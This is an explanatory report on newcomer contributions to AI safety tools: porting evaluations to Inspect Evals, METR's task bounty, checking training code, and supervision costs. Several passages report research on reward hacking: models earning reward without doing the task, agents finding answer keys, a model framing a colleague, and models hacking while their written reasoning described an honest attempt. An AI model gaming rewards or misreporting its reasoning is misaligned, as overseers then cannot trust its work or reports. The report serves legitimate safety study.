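A contributor who doesn't know the original setting will be tempted to try several until one gives a score in range, which weakens the check. The faulty port in the table passes 29% of the time on 100 questions. If the contributor tries three settings that make no real difference, each on 100 fresh questions, the port has about a 64% chance of passing at least once. It is safer to choose the setting in advance, give the reason in the log, and report every run.

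Sometimes the original code is wrong. Suppose Stockroom's scorer takes the first capital letter from A to D that stands alone in the reply. If the model writes "A common mistake is to keep these together, so the answer is C", the scorer records A. The contributor can copy the bug and get 80%, or fix it and get 86%, which is a better measurement but breaks the 5% rule. The specification doesn't cover this choice. A reasonable approach is to copy the bug first, to confirm that the rest of the port matches, then fix it and publish both numbers. However, the corrected version has no reference result, and its scores are not comparable with those in earlier papers. As of May 2026, Inspect Evals asked contributors to document any discrepancy and its cause.

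The rule is least useful for agent tasks, because these tests are often small, the tasks differ greatly from each other, and the model may fail all of them. If the paper reports 0% and the port gives 0%, the results match, but they would also match if the port failed to give the agent its files. The usual formula for standard error doesn't help, because it gives zero when there are no successes. A model with a 14% chance of success on each task would still fail all 20 tasks in a test about 5% of the time.

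To find out why an agent failed, contributors have to read the logs, the step-by-step records of what the model wrote and what its tools returned. They look for failures that aren't the model's fault. For example, *scBench* asks agents to analyse data on gene activity in single cells, with a default limit of ten minutes per task. According to its Inspect Evals page, the limit includes downloading the data, which averages four minutes on a first run and can take all ten, leaving no time for the analysis. Someone who saw only the score would conclude that the model was bad at biology. *ReconBench* (Amanfu, 2026) replicated a study that had language models reconstruct the signalling network of heart cells, and traced the main failure to a mismatch between the format of the answers and the code that extracted them.

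Logs can also show that a success is false, for instance because the agent found the answer key on the computer. As of March 2026, Inspect Evals had an automatic log reader that looked for outside obstacles such as missing software, correct answers in the wrong format, refusals, and successes by unintended means. The project considered an error rate of 10% or less good and 5% ideal. Inspect Evals' *Evaluation Checklist*, from April 2026, required a log analysis for every model in the report, using a random sample of 100 runs if there were more than 100. It also required a separate assessment of whether the evaluation measured what its name suggested, which a matching score doesn't show.

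Reading logs remains the part of this work most open to outsiders. *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), which Inspect Evals released on 23 November, limits pull requests to contributors the maintainers have approved in advance, but anyone can still report a faulty evaluation and upload logs that demonstrate the problem.

### Writing a test from scratch

Someone who ports an evaluation gets the idea and most of the specification from the paper. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do and whether they could be dangerous, paid outsiders separately for ideas, specifications and tested implementations through a task bounty it announced in December 2023. It asked for tasks that would take a skilled person at least two hours and ideally more than 20.

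METR paid $20, as a 10% chance of $200, for an idea that it developed into a specification, and $200 for a specification it liked. From February 2024, a working implementation earned about three times the cost of hiring a person to do the task. If the task took an engineer ten hours at $100 an hour, the implementation would earn $3,000, or $4,500 with a 50% bonus for filling an important gap.

According to METR's *Specification* page, authors had to describe the agent's instructions and resources, the steps to a solution, the time a person would need, and the scoring. METR offered feedback within a few days, before the author had written much code. The plan for an Inspect Evals port has the same purpose, but the porter looks up details that a METR author had to invent.

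The bigger difference was in the checking. A new task has no published score to match, so METR relied on a human tester. Its *Quality Assurance* page required someone other than the author, with relevant skills but no inside knowledge, to attempt the task with the same resources as the agent and record the time it took. The tester might find a missing file, ambiguous instructions or a shortcut the author hadn't noticed. METR expected this testing to be a substantial share of the total work. For very long tasks it accepted a lighter check, in which the tester explored the materials, explained how they would approach the problem and could receive hints.

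The human check also had problems. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* describes how its author had to recruit and manage the tester personally. No one in METR's own timed trials completed the task, so METR's estimate of its length rested mainly on the hours the tester reported, and both author and tester earned more if that number was higher. The author was confident that both had been honest but remained uneasy about the incentive. METR's data also gave 18 hours for the easy version of the task and 10 for the hard one. These problems seem to have done limited damage, since the overall trend barely changed when the author repeated METR's analysis of how quickly AI agents are progressing to longer tasks, leaving out every task whose length was an estimate.

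METR had paid out more than $100,000 by the time it stopped taking submissions on 18 November 2024, according to the *Introduction* to its guide for task authors. A researcher who worked on the analysis replied to the contributor that making good tasks from scratch was very expensive, and that the team had made about as few as it could while keeping the error bars acceptable. Timing people on the tasks had cost over $150,000, in addition to the bounty.

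## What can newcomers do in training infrastructure, and does that work help safety?

Training code changes a model's weights, which researchers using TransformerLens or Inspect usually leave alone. It loads a batch of examples, runs the model on them and computes a loss, a number that is higher when the model's predictions are worse. It then computes the gradient, which shows how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, and a component called the optimizer uses the gradient to adjust the weights. A training run repeats this step many times and periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the run's state on disk, so that a crash doesn't destroy days of work.

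In supervised fine-tuning, researchers train an existing model further on examples of the answers they want. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates its own answers, a scoring program gives each one a reward, and training makes highly rewarded answers more likely.

Safety researchers often train models so they can study them. A model organism, for instance, is a model that researchers deliberately give a flaw to see whether their tools find it.

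### Which training code do safety researchers use?

One safety team, at the UK AI Security Institute, has named the library it used for training, Hugging Face's open-source TRL. Anthropic had found that models that learned to reward hack (earn the reward without doing the task) in its training environments also misbehaved on unrelated tests. The team wanted to study why, but it had neither Anthropic's training code nor Claude's weights. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) reproduced the experiment with open models and TRL, and added several speed improvements to the library. They used Inspect to run the models' code in isolation and score it.

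Recommendations for training tools are easier to find than reports of people using them. *Tips and Code for Empirical Research Workflows* (Hughes and Perez, early 2025) suggests Unsloth for training large models on one GPU, Axolotl for training on several, and openweights for running many jobs on rented machines. Hughes and Perez also released a shared repository of safety tools, including some for fine-tuning, and described contributing to it as a good way to build skills for a job at a lab like Anthropic. Some projects don't need a shared trainer. One commenter on the guide often starts with a plain training loop, a one-billion-parameter model and a single GPU.

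Companies build most of the larger RL libraries. ByteDance Seed's *verl* (2026) began inside ByteDance, a Chinese technology company, and a wider community now maintains it. Anyscale's *Open Source RL Libraries for LLMs* also lists NeMo-RL from NVIDIA, ROLL from Alibaba and AReaL from Ant Research. These libraries are general-purpose, so improvements to them can help people outside safety research too.

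### The checkpoint test

Suppose a user reports that a fine-tuning run behaves strangely after a restart. Fixing this is a well-specified task, because the run should go exactly as it would have gone without the interruption. Datarax's *Checkpointing and Resumable Training Guide*, written for an open-source data-loading library, describes a test with three phases. With 200 steps, it works like this:

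1. Train a small model for 200 steps without a break, recording the loss at every step and the final weights.
2. Start again with the same random seed, save a checkpoint after step 100 and stop the run.
3. Build a fresh model, optimizer and data loader, load the checkpoint, and train for the remaining 100 steps.

The losses from step 101 onwards and the final weights must match those of the unbroken run. The third phase is safest in a new process, because anything still in memory could hide something missing from the checkpoint.

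The weights alone are not enough to resume a run. NVIDIA's documentation distinguishes a full resume from loading only the weights, which leaves out the state of the optimizer, the random-number generator, the data loader and the learning-rate schedule (the learning rate controls how far each update moves the weights). Each omission affects the losses differently:

| What the resumed run lacks | What happens after step 100 | First loss that differs |
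|---|---|---|
| Trained weights | The model starts again from its original weights | 101, usually by a lot |
| Position in the data | The model sees the first 100 batches again | 101, often lower than it should be |
| Random-number state | Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, picks different parts | 101, usually by a little |
| Optimizer state | The next update has the wrong size and direction | 102 |
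| Position in the schedule | The next update uses the wrong learning rate | 102 |

The last two appear one step later because the code computes each loss before it updates the weights. If loss 101 matches and loss 102 doesn't, the contributor should look at the optimizer and the schedule first. This also means no loss reflects the 200th update, which is one reason to compare the final weights too.

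When training restarts without the saved optimizer state, the error is easy to overlook. Adam, a common optimizer, moves each weight by the learning rate times m/√v, where m is a running average of the weight's recent gradients and v is a running average of their squares. Suppose a weight's gradient is +1 or −1 at random. With Adam's usual settings, most of the recent gradients cancel out, so m is typically about √(0.1/1.9) ≈ 0.23 in size, while v is 1, and the typical update is 0.23 times the learning rate. On the first step after the restart, the averages contain only one gradient, so the ratio is exactly 1 in size and the weight moves more than four times as far as usual. Training may well recover within a few dozen steps, leaving a bump in the loss that looks like noise.

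Losing the position in the data is worse, because the model repeats batches it has already trained on. It predicts those batches better, so the loss may improve. Somebody who only checked that the loss kept falling would approve the broken code.

The test itself can also be wrong. Prime Intellect demonstrates resuming in prime-rl, its open-source RL trainer, by running 20 steps and then restarting with a limit of 40. In a trainer whose learning rate falls to zero by the last step, that method would give the interrupted and unbroken runs different schedules, so their losses would differ even before the checkpoint. The contributor should instead set a limit of 200 steps for both runs and interrupt one at step 100.

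How closely the losses should match depends on how reproducible the runs are. AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility* distinguishes runs that follow the same trajectory because they share a seed, which is easy to arrange, from runs that are identical to the last bit. Because of rounding, even two unbroken runs on a GPU may not agree exactly. A contributor can check by running phase 1 twice. If the two runs are identical, the resumed run should match them exactly too. If not, the contributor can switch on deterministic settings or run a tiny model on a CPU.

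RL makes the test harder. In prime-rl, separate programs generate the answers, organise them and train on them, and small timing differences can affect which version of the model writes a given answer. THUDM's *Reproducibility* explains how to make runs of slime, another RL trainer, bitwise identical, but doing so requires special settings in both the generation and training software.

### Other tasks with a clear check

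A training environment is much like an evaluation, except that the score becomes a reward, so a newcomer who has ported an evaluation could port one of these. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, describes a testbed for reward hacking. It has 26 kinds of exploit, each with a scoring program that the exploit can fool, and one secure scoring program. A newcomer could port and test it without training a model. They could write one cheating answer for each exploit and confirm that it passes the flawed scorer and fails the secure one. An honest solution should pass both.

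Adding a logging or evaluation hook, which measures something while the model trains, is a smaller job. Golechha and colleagues logged how often the model hacked and searched its written reasoning for words about hacking. A contributor can check such measurements by recalculating them from saved answers. They should also run the same 200 steps with the hook on and off and compare the losses. A hook that generates sample answers may use up random numbers or leave dropout switched off when training resumes, and either would change the training run.

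Adding a model to prime-rl resembles writing an architecture adapter. The generating program and the training program each contain their own version of the model, and if the two assign different probabilities to the same words, the updates are wrong. Prime Intellect measures the difference with KL divergence, which is zero when the probabilities are identical. In 2026 its rules required a value below 0.015 at each of 20 steps, unless the contributor could justify an exception. Contributors can do most of the work on a model with about half a billion weights, using one or two GPUs. They train it briefly first, since random weights can hide mistakes, as they did with Heron's cap on logits. Outsiders can't run the project's GPU tests from their own copies of the code, so a maintainer has to run them.

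BlueDot suggests raising GPU use and spreading an experiment over several machines. Contributors can also check this work, provided that the change shouldn't affect the results. For example, prime-rl's nightly tests check that several ways of dividing a run among GPUs give the same first step as a single GPU. A contributor should measure speed in useful words processed per second, because a GPU can be fully busy processing the blank padding that makes short examples as long as the others.

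Anyone who wants to work on the underlying libraries should read their current contribution rules first. In 2026, Hugging Face's *Contribute to 🤗 Transformers* asked first-time contributors not to use coding agents for issues or pull requests.

### Why most training changes have no such check

The biggest speed improvements often change what the trainer computes. Suppose an RL run takes 90 seconds to generate a batch of answers and then 30 seconds to update the weights, or 120 seconds per step. If the model generates the next batch during the update, a step takes 90 seconds. Golechha and colleagues made a change of this kind to TRL. With this change, though, the trainer learns from answers written by a slightly older version of the model, so the losses will differ even if the code is correct. The contributor has to show that, averaged over many runs, the new version trains models equally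 well.

Measuring those averages takes many training runs. Golechha and colleagues trained Olmo 7B, an open model, twice with the same settings and different random seeds. On a test of whether the model would frame a colleague, one trained model misbehaved 65% of the time and the other 39%. Those results imply a standard deviation of about 18 points, though two runs give only a rough estimate. At that spread, a contributor would need about 26 runs each of the old and new code to measure the effect of a change to within 10 points. *Steering RL Training*, a comparison of ways to prevent reward hacking, also called multiple seeds critical.

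Errors in training code also tend not to stop the run. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a ByteDance run on a thousand GPUs that raised an alert after more than 3,000 steps. Expert developers spent five days rerunning it with different settings and made no progress. The cause was a timing bug that corrupted a few rows of one table when rare combinations of tokens appeared. At the first step where the faulty run differed from a correct one, both losses were above 4 and they differed by 0.00001.

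Their tool compares two runs operation by operation and reports where their numbers first differ. It cut diagnosis from days to minutes and also found bugs in open-source training software. It is a more general form of the checkpoint test and, like that test, only works when both runs are meant to compute the same thing.

Configuration mistakes can be just as easy to miss. Golechha and colleagues taught some models about the reward hacks through invented documents and told others about them in the prompt. They also accidentally trained a group with both. Those runs finished normally and produced some of the most extreme misbehaviour in the project.

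Even a deliberate training choice can have harmful side effects that nobody is measuring. Some researchers recommend mixing ordinary chat data into the training of model organisms to avoid leaving artificial traces in their activations. *How to train your model organism* (2026) tested this on models with planted medical biases, and in all six comparisons the mixing made the models' written reasoning less like the original model's. With one chat dataset, 11.1% of the reasoning was in bulleted lists, compared with 1.5% originally. A newcomer could implement the mixing correctly, pass every unit test and still make the model organism less realistic.

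### Does better training code speed up AI capabilities?

Making an RL library faster helps everyone who uses it, including companies that want more capable models. According to industry analysts at SemiAnalysis, the efficiency of an RL system determines how much RL a developer can afford and therefore how capable its models can become. If safety researchers are a small minority of a library's users, most of the benefit goes to other work, and the contribution may increase the risks more than it reduces them.

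One reply is that most use of these libraries is general, and a newcomer's contribution barely affects it. ByteDance and NVIDIA employ engineers to improve their own software, and those engineers would probably have fixed an important bug soon anyway. I think this is right about most small fixes, but it's an awkward defence of contributing.

 If somebody else would have made the same fix within weeks, the newcomer did little for safety researchers either.

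A better reply is that safety teams outside the large laboratories lack good training code, while the laboratories have their own. Golechha and colleagues called their lack of access a blocker, and the open tools let them check Anthropic's safety result independently. They found that reward hacking led to misbehaviour much less consistently than Anthropic had reported. Two of their four models also became more misaligned after reading the invented documents, before any RL, an effect Anthropic had not reported. They saw tentative signs that a commonly used penalty for drifting too far from the starting model led models to hack while their written reasoning described an honest attempt. However, the team didn't release its improved trainer, because the code was tied to internal systems. The team also ran most of the experiments on a national supercomputing cluster, so a smaller group with the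 same code might still lack the computing power.

It is clear who builds these projects, but there is little evidence about who uses them, and download counts don't show what people are training. There are a few direct reports for safety-specific code. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* released two environments, one where a model can overwrite the tests that grade its code and one that partly rewards it for flattering medical patients. Manifund's *Mitigating Reward Hacking Through RL Training Interventions*, a funding request for the same line of work, mentions that other teams already use the code, though applicants have an obvious reason to include this.

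The objection is therefore strongest against general speed improvements to a library like verl, and weakest against building environments with known loopholes, measuring misbehaviour, and repairing a safety team's own trainer. A newcomer who takes the objection seriously can still do training work by choosing one of these last three tasks.

Evaluation tools can also be used for training. Adding a training loop to an evaluation with an automatic scorer turns it into an RL environment, and Golechha and colleagues used Inspect this way. Porting a difficult coding test could therefore help a company train better coding models. A test of whether a model lies under pressure is less useful for that purpose, but a developer who trained on it might produce a model that passes the test without being more honest.

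The objection is weaker for interpretability tools. An adapter for TransformerLens doesn't make training cheaper, and a company would benefit only if it turned a discovery about a model's internals into a better training method.

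## How much supervision does the work need?

A contributor who ports an evaluation or writes an adapter can check much of the work without asking anyone. If supervising these tasks therefore takes little time, they would suit a field with few supervisors. Gergő Gaspar, who interviews the leaders of AI safety training programmes, describes a shortage of experienced professionals that limits how many people can be managed. Inspect Evals is a good test case because its maintainers have described how they supervised volunteers and how much time they had for it.

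### The volunteer groups

In the five-week groups that Abbas and colleagues describe, one technical project manager oversaw five to ten volunteer engineers. After a week of onboarding, the manager and a peer reviewed each volunteer's plan and later the draft pull request. The volunteer then submitted a finished version with a report of the results. A requirements document set a deliverable for every week, and the group held short progress meetings. Volunteers also worked in pairs, running each other's code on part of the dataset.

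So the manager looked at each port at least twice, and somebody still had to read the logs by hand.

Abbas and colleagues don't report how many hours this took, but we can make a rough estimate. Arcadia Impact's autumn 2025 funding request listed its technical program manager at about 20 hours a week. If the manager of a volunteer group worked the same hours and spent all of them on that group, five weeks would come to 100 hours, or 10 to 20 hours per volunteer. The actual figure could be lower, since the person in that post also had other duties, or higher, since an earlier manager may have worked full time. The table shows how much the estimate depends on this assumption.

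| Manager's hours per week on the group | Hours per volunteer, group of 5 | Hours per volunteer, group of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5 |
| 20 | 20 | 10 |
| 40 | 40 | 20 |

These figures exclude peers' time and the time maintainers spent reviewing the finished pull requests. Even so, each volunteer seems to have taken a few hours of a manager's time per week, which is a fair amount for tasks that come with their own specification.

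Joe Hardie, Arcadia Impact's co-director, told Gaspar that quite a few of the volunteers were experienced software engineers who hadn't worked in AI safety before. For the first round, Arcadia Impact mostly invited people it already knew. Students would probably have needed more help.

Arcadia Impact also runs a part-time research programme for students, which gives some idea of how much supervision the specification saved. Its mentors propose the research questions, help design each project and guide the work over eight weeks. In the Inspect Evals groups, the published paper had already supplied the question and most of the design, so the manager could start by checking a volunteer's plan against it.

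### The maintainers' hours

By autumn 2025, Arcadia Impact had set response-time targets for the maintainers of Inspect Evals because contributors and users found slow replies a serious problem. Pull requests were to get a first response within three days and further responses within 24 hours. Bug reports were to get a response within three days, usually including a fix.

Arcadia Impact calculated from past data that its engineers needed at least 68 hours to meet the targets more than 80% of the time, but it expected to have fewer than 45. The request gives no period for these hours, but they are probably weekly, because the project had funding for 1.2 full-time posts, which comes to 45 hours a week at 37.5 hours per post. Arcadia Impact had asked the AI Security Institute to raise the number of posts from 1.5 to 3.0, but the number fell because the institute's budget was tight and the contract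 now had to cover value-added tax.

The 68 hours also did not include time for a growing number of pull requests or for urgent requests from important users, who sometimes needed an answer within about a day.

Arcadia Impact was asking for money, so it had a reason to stress the shortage. The contributors it quoted sounded happy with the service. One usually got a review within 24 hours, and another had five of six pull requests reviewed within three business days. But Arcadia Impact had requested supporting statements. It had also often paid contractors from its own budget to keep up, so the quick reviews may have depended partly on money that the contract didn't provide.

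Funders, including Nanda, covered the $50,000 that Arcadia Impact asked for. Its budget for the three months was then about £90,000 for the equivalent of roughly three full-time posts, or around £60 per hour of staff time. At that rate, the 10 to 20 hours estimated above would cost £600 to £1,200 per volunteer. That may be a good price for a working evaluation and a trained contributor, but volunteer work still needs funding.

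### What happens to good first issues elsewhere

There is more data on newcomers to ordinary open-source software. *A Longitudinal Analysis of Good First Issue Practices and Newcomer Pull Requests* (Hoshikawa, Tanaka and colleagues, 2026) covers 37 popular GitHub projects from July 2021 to June 2025. The researchers started with the 50 active repositories with the most stars and removed those that weren't software or didn't use GitHub's issues. Among the remaining projects' 406,826 issues, 3,300 had a "good first issue" label or an equivalent. The researchers collected 1,117 pull requests that newcomers had opened to resolve the labeled issues.

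In this study, a newcomer is anyone opening their first pull request in that repository. Some had probably been programming for decades, so the results may overstate how well beginners would do.

Newcomers took up 891 of the 3,300 issues, or 27%, and the share stayed between 25% and 29% each year. But maintainers merged only 42.2% of the newcomers' pull requests from the year to June 2025, down from 61.9% of those from the year to June 2023.

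Some of the later pull requests were still open when the researchers collected the data, five months after the period ended. If maintainers merged all of them, the figure for the last year would rise to 52.8%. That is unlikely, because maintainers had merged 95% of the successful pull requests within about 80 days of opening.

A newcomer working alone can control the size of a change and the length of its description, but in the study neither predicted whether maintainers would merge it. Merged and unmerged pull requests both changed a median of two files. Descriptions became 57% longer over the four years, but the merge rate fell.

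The type of task made more difference. Bug fixes, which tend to have a clear end result, were merged most often overall (68.7%, compared with 54.4% for new features). But their merge rate also fell the most, from 83.5% in the year to June 2023 to 45.9% two years later, while the rate for features barely changed. A clear goal therefore doesn't seem to guarantee that a contribution will be merged.

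Hoshikawa and colleagues couldn't establish why the rate fell. One possible cause is the growing number of low-quality pull requests written with AI. According to ezyang's *OSS code review, in the era of LLMs* (2026), the increase has led some projects to refuse all outside contributions.

These percentages don't apply directly to safety tools, because the 37 projects are among the most popular on GitHub. A newcomer to a smaller project may get a maintainer's attention more easily, though there will be fewer maintainers.

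### How much help do newcomers get?

Newcomers can still need help with issues labelled for beginners. In *Is It Enough to Recommend Tasks to Newcomers?*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2023) examined 48,402 closed good first issues on GitHub. They defined newcomers as people with fewer than three commits (saved changes) to the project, and experts as the project's top 20% of contributors over the previous year.

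Experts commented on about 70% of the issues. Typically one expert made two comments, so the help was brief. Half of the experts' first replies to newcomers came within 8.5 hours and three quarters within 4.25 days, but the slowest tenth took more than 56 days. That is too late for somebody trying to fit a first contribution into a few free weeks.

Tan and colleagues then compared 1,020 issues solved by newcomers with 1,020 solved by experienced developers. After allowing for factors such as the project's popularity, they found that issues with an expert involved were more likely to have been solved by a newcomer, with a coefficient of 0.71. They interpret this as a 71% increase in success. But if the model is logistic, as is usual for a yes-or-no outcome, the coefficient is a change in the logarithm of the odds. The odds would then be e^0.71 ≈ 2 times as high, which is a bigger effect than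 71%.

The study doesn't prove that expert comments caused the success. Experienced developers have little reason to discuss an issue they fix alone, so the issues they solve would have fewer expert comments even if such comments were useless to newcomers. Among issues where an expert was involved, newcomers were less likely to solve those with more expert comments, probably because harder problems need more discussion.

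Tan and colleagues also surveyed participants about what newcomers find difficult. Newcomers gave the highest difficulty rating to not knowing how to start and getting no response. They rated being unclear about the goal of the issue as only moderately difficult. Only 11 newcomers and 32 experts answered, so the ranking is tentative. But it suggests that a clear specification may solve one of the easier problems, and that a newcomer who understands the goal could still get stuck waiting for a reply.

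### Do they stay?

Supervision is more worthwhile if the newcomer comes back, since a second contribution usually takes less explaining than a first. Of the 1,020 issues that newcomers solved in Tan and colleagues' sample, 524, or about half, were followed by another contribution to the project from the same newcomer. *Same Project, Different Start* (Ouf and Guizani, 2026) cites a similar earlier finding that half of contributors to open-source projects contribute only once.

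If only half of the Inspect Evals volunteers returned, the estimate of 10 to 20 hours per volunteer would become 20 to 40 hours for each one who returned. Arcadia Impact chose many of its volunteers from its own network, so they may well have been more committed and returned at a higher rate.

In Tan and colleagues' model, newcomers who had an expert involved in their first issue had roughly half the odds of contributing again (the coefficient was −0.74). People who can solve an issue without help are probably more skilled or more determined, and would be more likely to continue in any case, so this doesn't show that help drives people away. The model also explained very little of the variation in who returned.

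Ouf and Guizani studied newcomers who had got past their first contribution. Across 330 projects, they compared 2,001 who joined through organised events with 2,001 who joined independently. They matched each pair by project and number of commits, and included only people with at least three commits. They counted someone as having left after more than five months without activity.

Contributors who joined through events stayed for a median of 8.2 months, compared with 4.8 months for the others. They were also slightly more likely to join the small group who make 80% of a project's commits (12.1% versus 9.6%). The events included Google Summer of Code, in which a mentor works with a newcomer for about three months, and Hacktoberfest, which rewards people for pull requests but doesn't assign mentors.

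Mentored newcomers were more likely than other event participants to reach the core group, at 14.0% against 10.6%, but their median stay was shorter, at 5.9 months against 9.8 for people from events without mentors. The 5.9 months covers everyone who had a mentor, while the 9.8 covers only people who carried on after their event, so the difference can't show that mentoring shortens a person's stay. Ouf and Guizani suggest that mentored people come to depend on the structure and drift away when the programme ends.

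A better sign of who would stay was how steadily people contributed in their first 12 weeks. Steady contributors stayed for a median of 13 months, compared with 8 months for those who began with a burst and then faded. This doesn't show that steady work makes people stay, since people who like a project are more likely both to work steadily and to stay.

A few contributors produce work worth many times the effort of supervising them. Matt Fisher volunteered with Arcadia Impact's engineering programme in July 2024 and by January 2025 was under contract as Inspect Evals' primary senior engineer. In *1 month full time contributing software to Inspect*, Anthony Duong describes planning a short project that turned into seven months' work. Maintainers merged 56 of Duong's pull requests across the Inspect projects, including 28 in the framework itself and 25 in Inspect Evals. Meridian Labs based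 two of its packages partly on Duong's code.

Neither Fisher nor Duong is a typical newcomer. Fisher had 20 years' experience as an engineer, and Duong already maintained other open-source tools, including SAELens. Duong also worked unpaid for five of the seven months, which most people can't afford to do. Each of those 56 pull requests needed a maintainer's review.

### What a specification can't do

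In Tan and colleagues' survey, both newcomers and experts gave the top rating to two kinds of technical help: explaining what the issue was about, and pointing out errors, limitations and side effects in the newcomer's code. A clear specification that a maintainer writes once for many people can replace much of the explaining, but someone still has to check the code in every pull request.

The contributor's own checks cover part of the review. A maintainer doesn't need to rerun the contributor's tests, but does need to ask whether they were the right ones. An adapter that swaps the names of two layers in Llama's MLP can still match every one of Hugging Face's outputs, and a port can land within five points of a published score by luck. Somebody has to read the code with these possibilities in mind. According to the Inspect Evals checklist, a human maintainer reviewed every new evaluation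 until May 2026, even after the contributor had completed a long checklist. The project's contribution guide also warns that reviewers test the code but can't find and fix every issue.

Debugging needs a different kind of help. A failed check can show a newcomer that something is wrong without showing where to look, as with the missing number of key heads in the Heron adapter. A maintainer who has seen that error before could identify the cause in a minute, while a newcomer might spend a day on it. This help saves time only if the maintainer is available that day.

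A newcomer can take up less of a supervisor's time by asking questions that are quick to answer, which means including the exact command, the first place where the two versions differ, and what they have already ruled out. Tan and colleagues found that unclear questions from newcomers were among the reasons for the longest delays.

Maintainers also have to keep an evaluation working after the newcomer's task ends. Evaluations depend on other software, and according to Arcadia Impact, some of those in Inspect Evals stopped working after a move to version 4.0.0 of Hugging Face's software. Others can start to behave differently without anyone noticing. Abbas and colleagues had to repeat their manual tests whenever somebody updated an evaluation, which they call a substantial overhead. If a newcomer ports an evaluation in three weeks and then leaves, the maintainers have to look after it for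 years.

By 2026 the collection had more than 120 evaluations, and this arrangement had become unsustainable, as Inspect Evals' *About the Register* explains. Evaluations that need different versions of the same library can't work in a single package, and the quality checks had become too slow to require for every submission. The project therefore stopped accepting new evaluation code in May 2026. Contributors now submit only a short file with the location of their evaluation. Most quality checks no longer block submissions, and their results are used to inform users instead.

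The change saves the maintainers time mostly by moving work to other people. The contributor now has to repair the evaluation when a library changes, and users have to judge whether to trust it. A newcomer can publish a port without waiting for approval, but no longer has a reviewer to read the code. The project offers a template, a checklist and automatic checks as a partial substitute. A newcomer who wants a person to review their work will probably have to find one before starting.

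## What is left for newcomers now that coding agents can write the code?

A well-specified task suits newcomers because they can check their work without asking an expert, but a coding agent can use the same check. An agent could write the Heron adapter, compare its outputs with Hugging Face's and correct the code. It can repeat this cycle without supervision for as long as someone pays for it.

Checks of this kind also help companies train agents. In reinforcement learning, it is easy to reward right answers when a test can check them, but hard to reward a research plan for being good. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up on three measures of progress, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can verify answers. Epoch AI warns that work without such checks may not have sped up as much.

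A check makes even an unreliable agent useful. If an agent completes a task half the time and its attempts are independent, at least one of four attempts will succeed 94% of the time, and the check will show which. Without a check, somebody would have to read all four to find one that worked. Real attempts aren't independent, because an agent that fails once often fails again for the same reason. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a 2026 essay by a member of METR's staff, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, but only four of them reliably. Retrying would have helped with the ten it solved unreliably, but probably not with the five it never solved.

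### What agents can do unaided

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's own agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure was 35%, up from 13%. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. Some of the improvement could therefore come from choosing more suitable tasks.

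Success also depended on the type of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, the agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs models for users. That code is too hard for most beginners, so the agents' weakness there does little to help newcomers.

METR measures an agent by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that the agent completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put public models at up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon has been doubling about every 3.6 months, which would multiply it by ten in a year. An experienced engineer could probably write an adapter for a family much like Llama in far less than 27 hours. Adapters and ports both look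 well within reach of current agents, though neither METR's figure nor OpenAI's is specifically about them.

Models did worse when METR gave them tasks that depend on judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. So agents seem much better at porting an evaluation than at inventing one. But METR's own researchers set the standard, and a newcomer's first evaluation might not meet it either.

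In interviews, researchers at OpenAI also criticised the agents' research judgment, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for the later GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that their own advantage in ideas would last.

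### How Inspect Evals became a register

Inspect Evals changed its rules twice in 2026. The first change, on 8 May, turned the collection into a register of evaluations that other people host. The published reasons were conflicting libraries and slow quality checks, not coding agents. Helm, a tool for installing software on clusters of servers, moved its shared collection to a register for similar reasons years before coding agents were common.

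The contributor's repository has to use Inspect, mark its tasks as Inspect requires, install with standard tools, and pin the versions of any outside data. The contributor submits a short file that describes the evaluation and gives the exact commit of the repository to use. According to the Inspect Evals guide to the register, programs check that the file has the right format, that the repository is public, that the commit exists, and that no other evaluation has the same name.

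Claude then reviews the code behind new entries and significant changes. It checks that each task exists and has a dataset and a scorer, that the description matches what the code does, and that the code doesn't do anything malicious, such as stealing passwords. A failed check blocks the entry until the contributor fixes the problem or a maintainer overrules the decision.

None of these checks compares the evaluation's score with the published one, so a port of Stockroom with a faulty scorer could enter the register as easily as a correct one. The contributor's own comparison with the published score therefore matters more than it did when a maintainer reviewed every port.

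Agents can do much of the porting too. Generality Labs, the London nonprofit that now maintains Inspect Evals, offers a template with step-by-step instructions for a coding agent to implement an evaluation, and a quality checklist that an agent can work through. In the project's workflows, the agent keeps a file of everything it is unsure about, for a person to check. For Stockroom, the agent might note that the paper doesn't give a temperature, and the contributor would choose one. But the agent can't list mistakes it hasn't noticed, such as a scorer that treats "A common mistake" as the answer A, so the contributor still has to read some of the replies.

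### The second change, and its missing reason

After the May change, anyone could still fix existing evaluations. The guide Inspect Evals published then encouraged contributors to use coding agents, provided that a person reviewed and tested the code before submitting it. Pull requests opened by an agent had to stay drafts until the contributor had read them. Contributors also had to write their own replies to human reviewers, because the maintainers didn't want to talk to an AI that wasn't labelled as one.

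By 25 September 2026, this route had also narrowed. That day's release of Inspect Evals, *inspect-evals 0.22.0* (2026), already included the rule that only pre-approved contributors can open pull requests. The maintainers use the logs that other people upload to judge how severe a problem is and what caused it.

The project announced this rule without giving a reason. The rule may be a response to a large number of agent-written pull requests, but the announcement doesn't mention AI, and the earlier guide had encouraged the use of agents. The shortage of maintainers' time that Arcadia Impact described in 2025 would explain the rule just as well. The announcement doesn't explain how to get approval, though the project invites people to get in touch.

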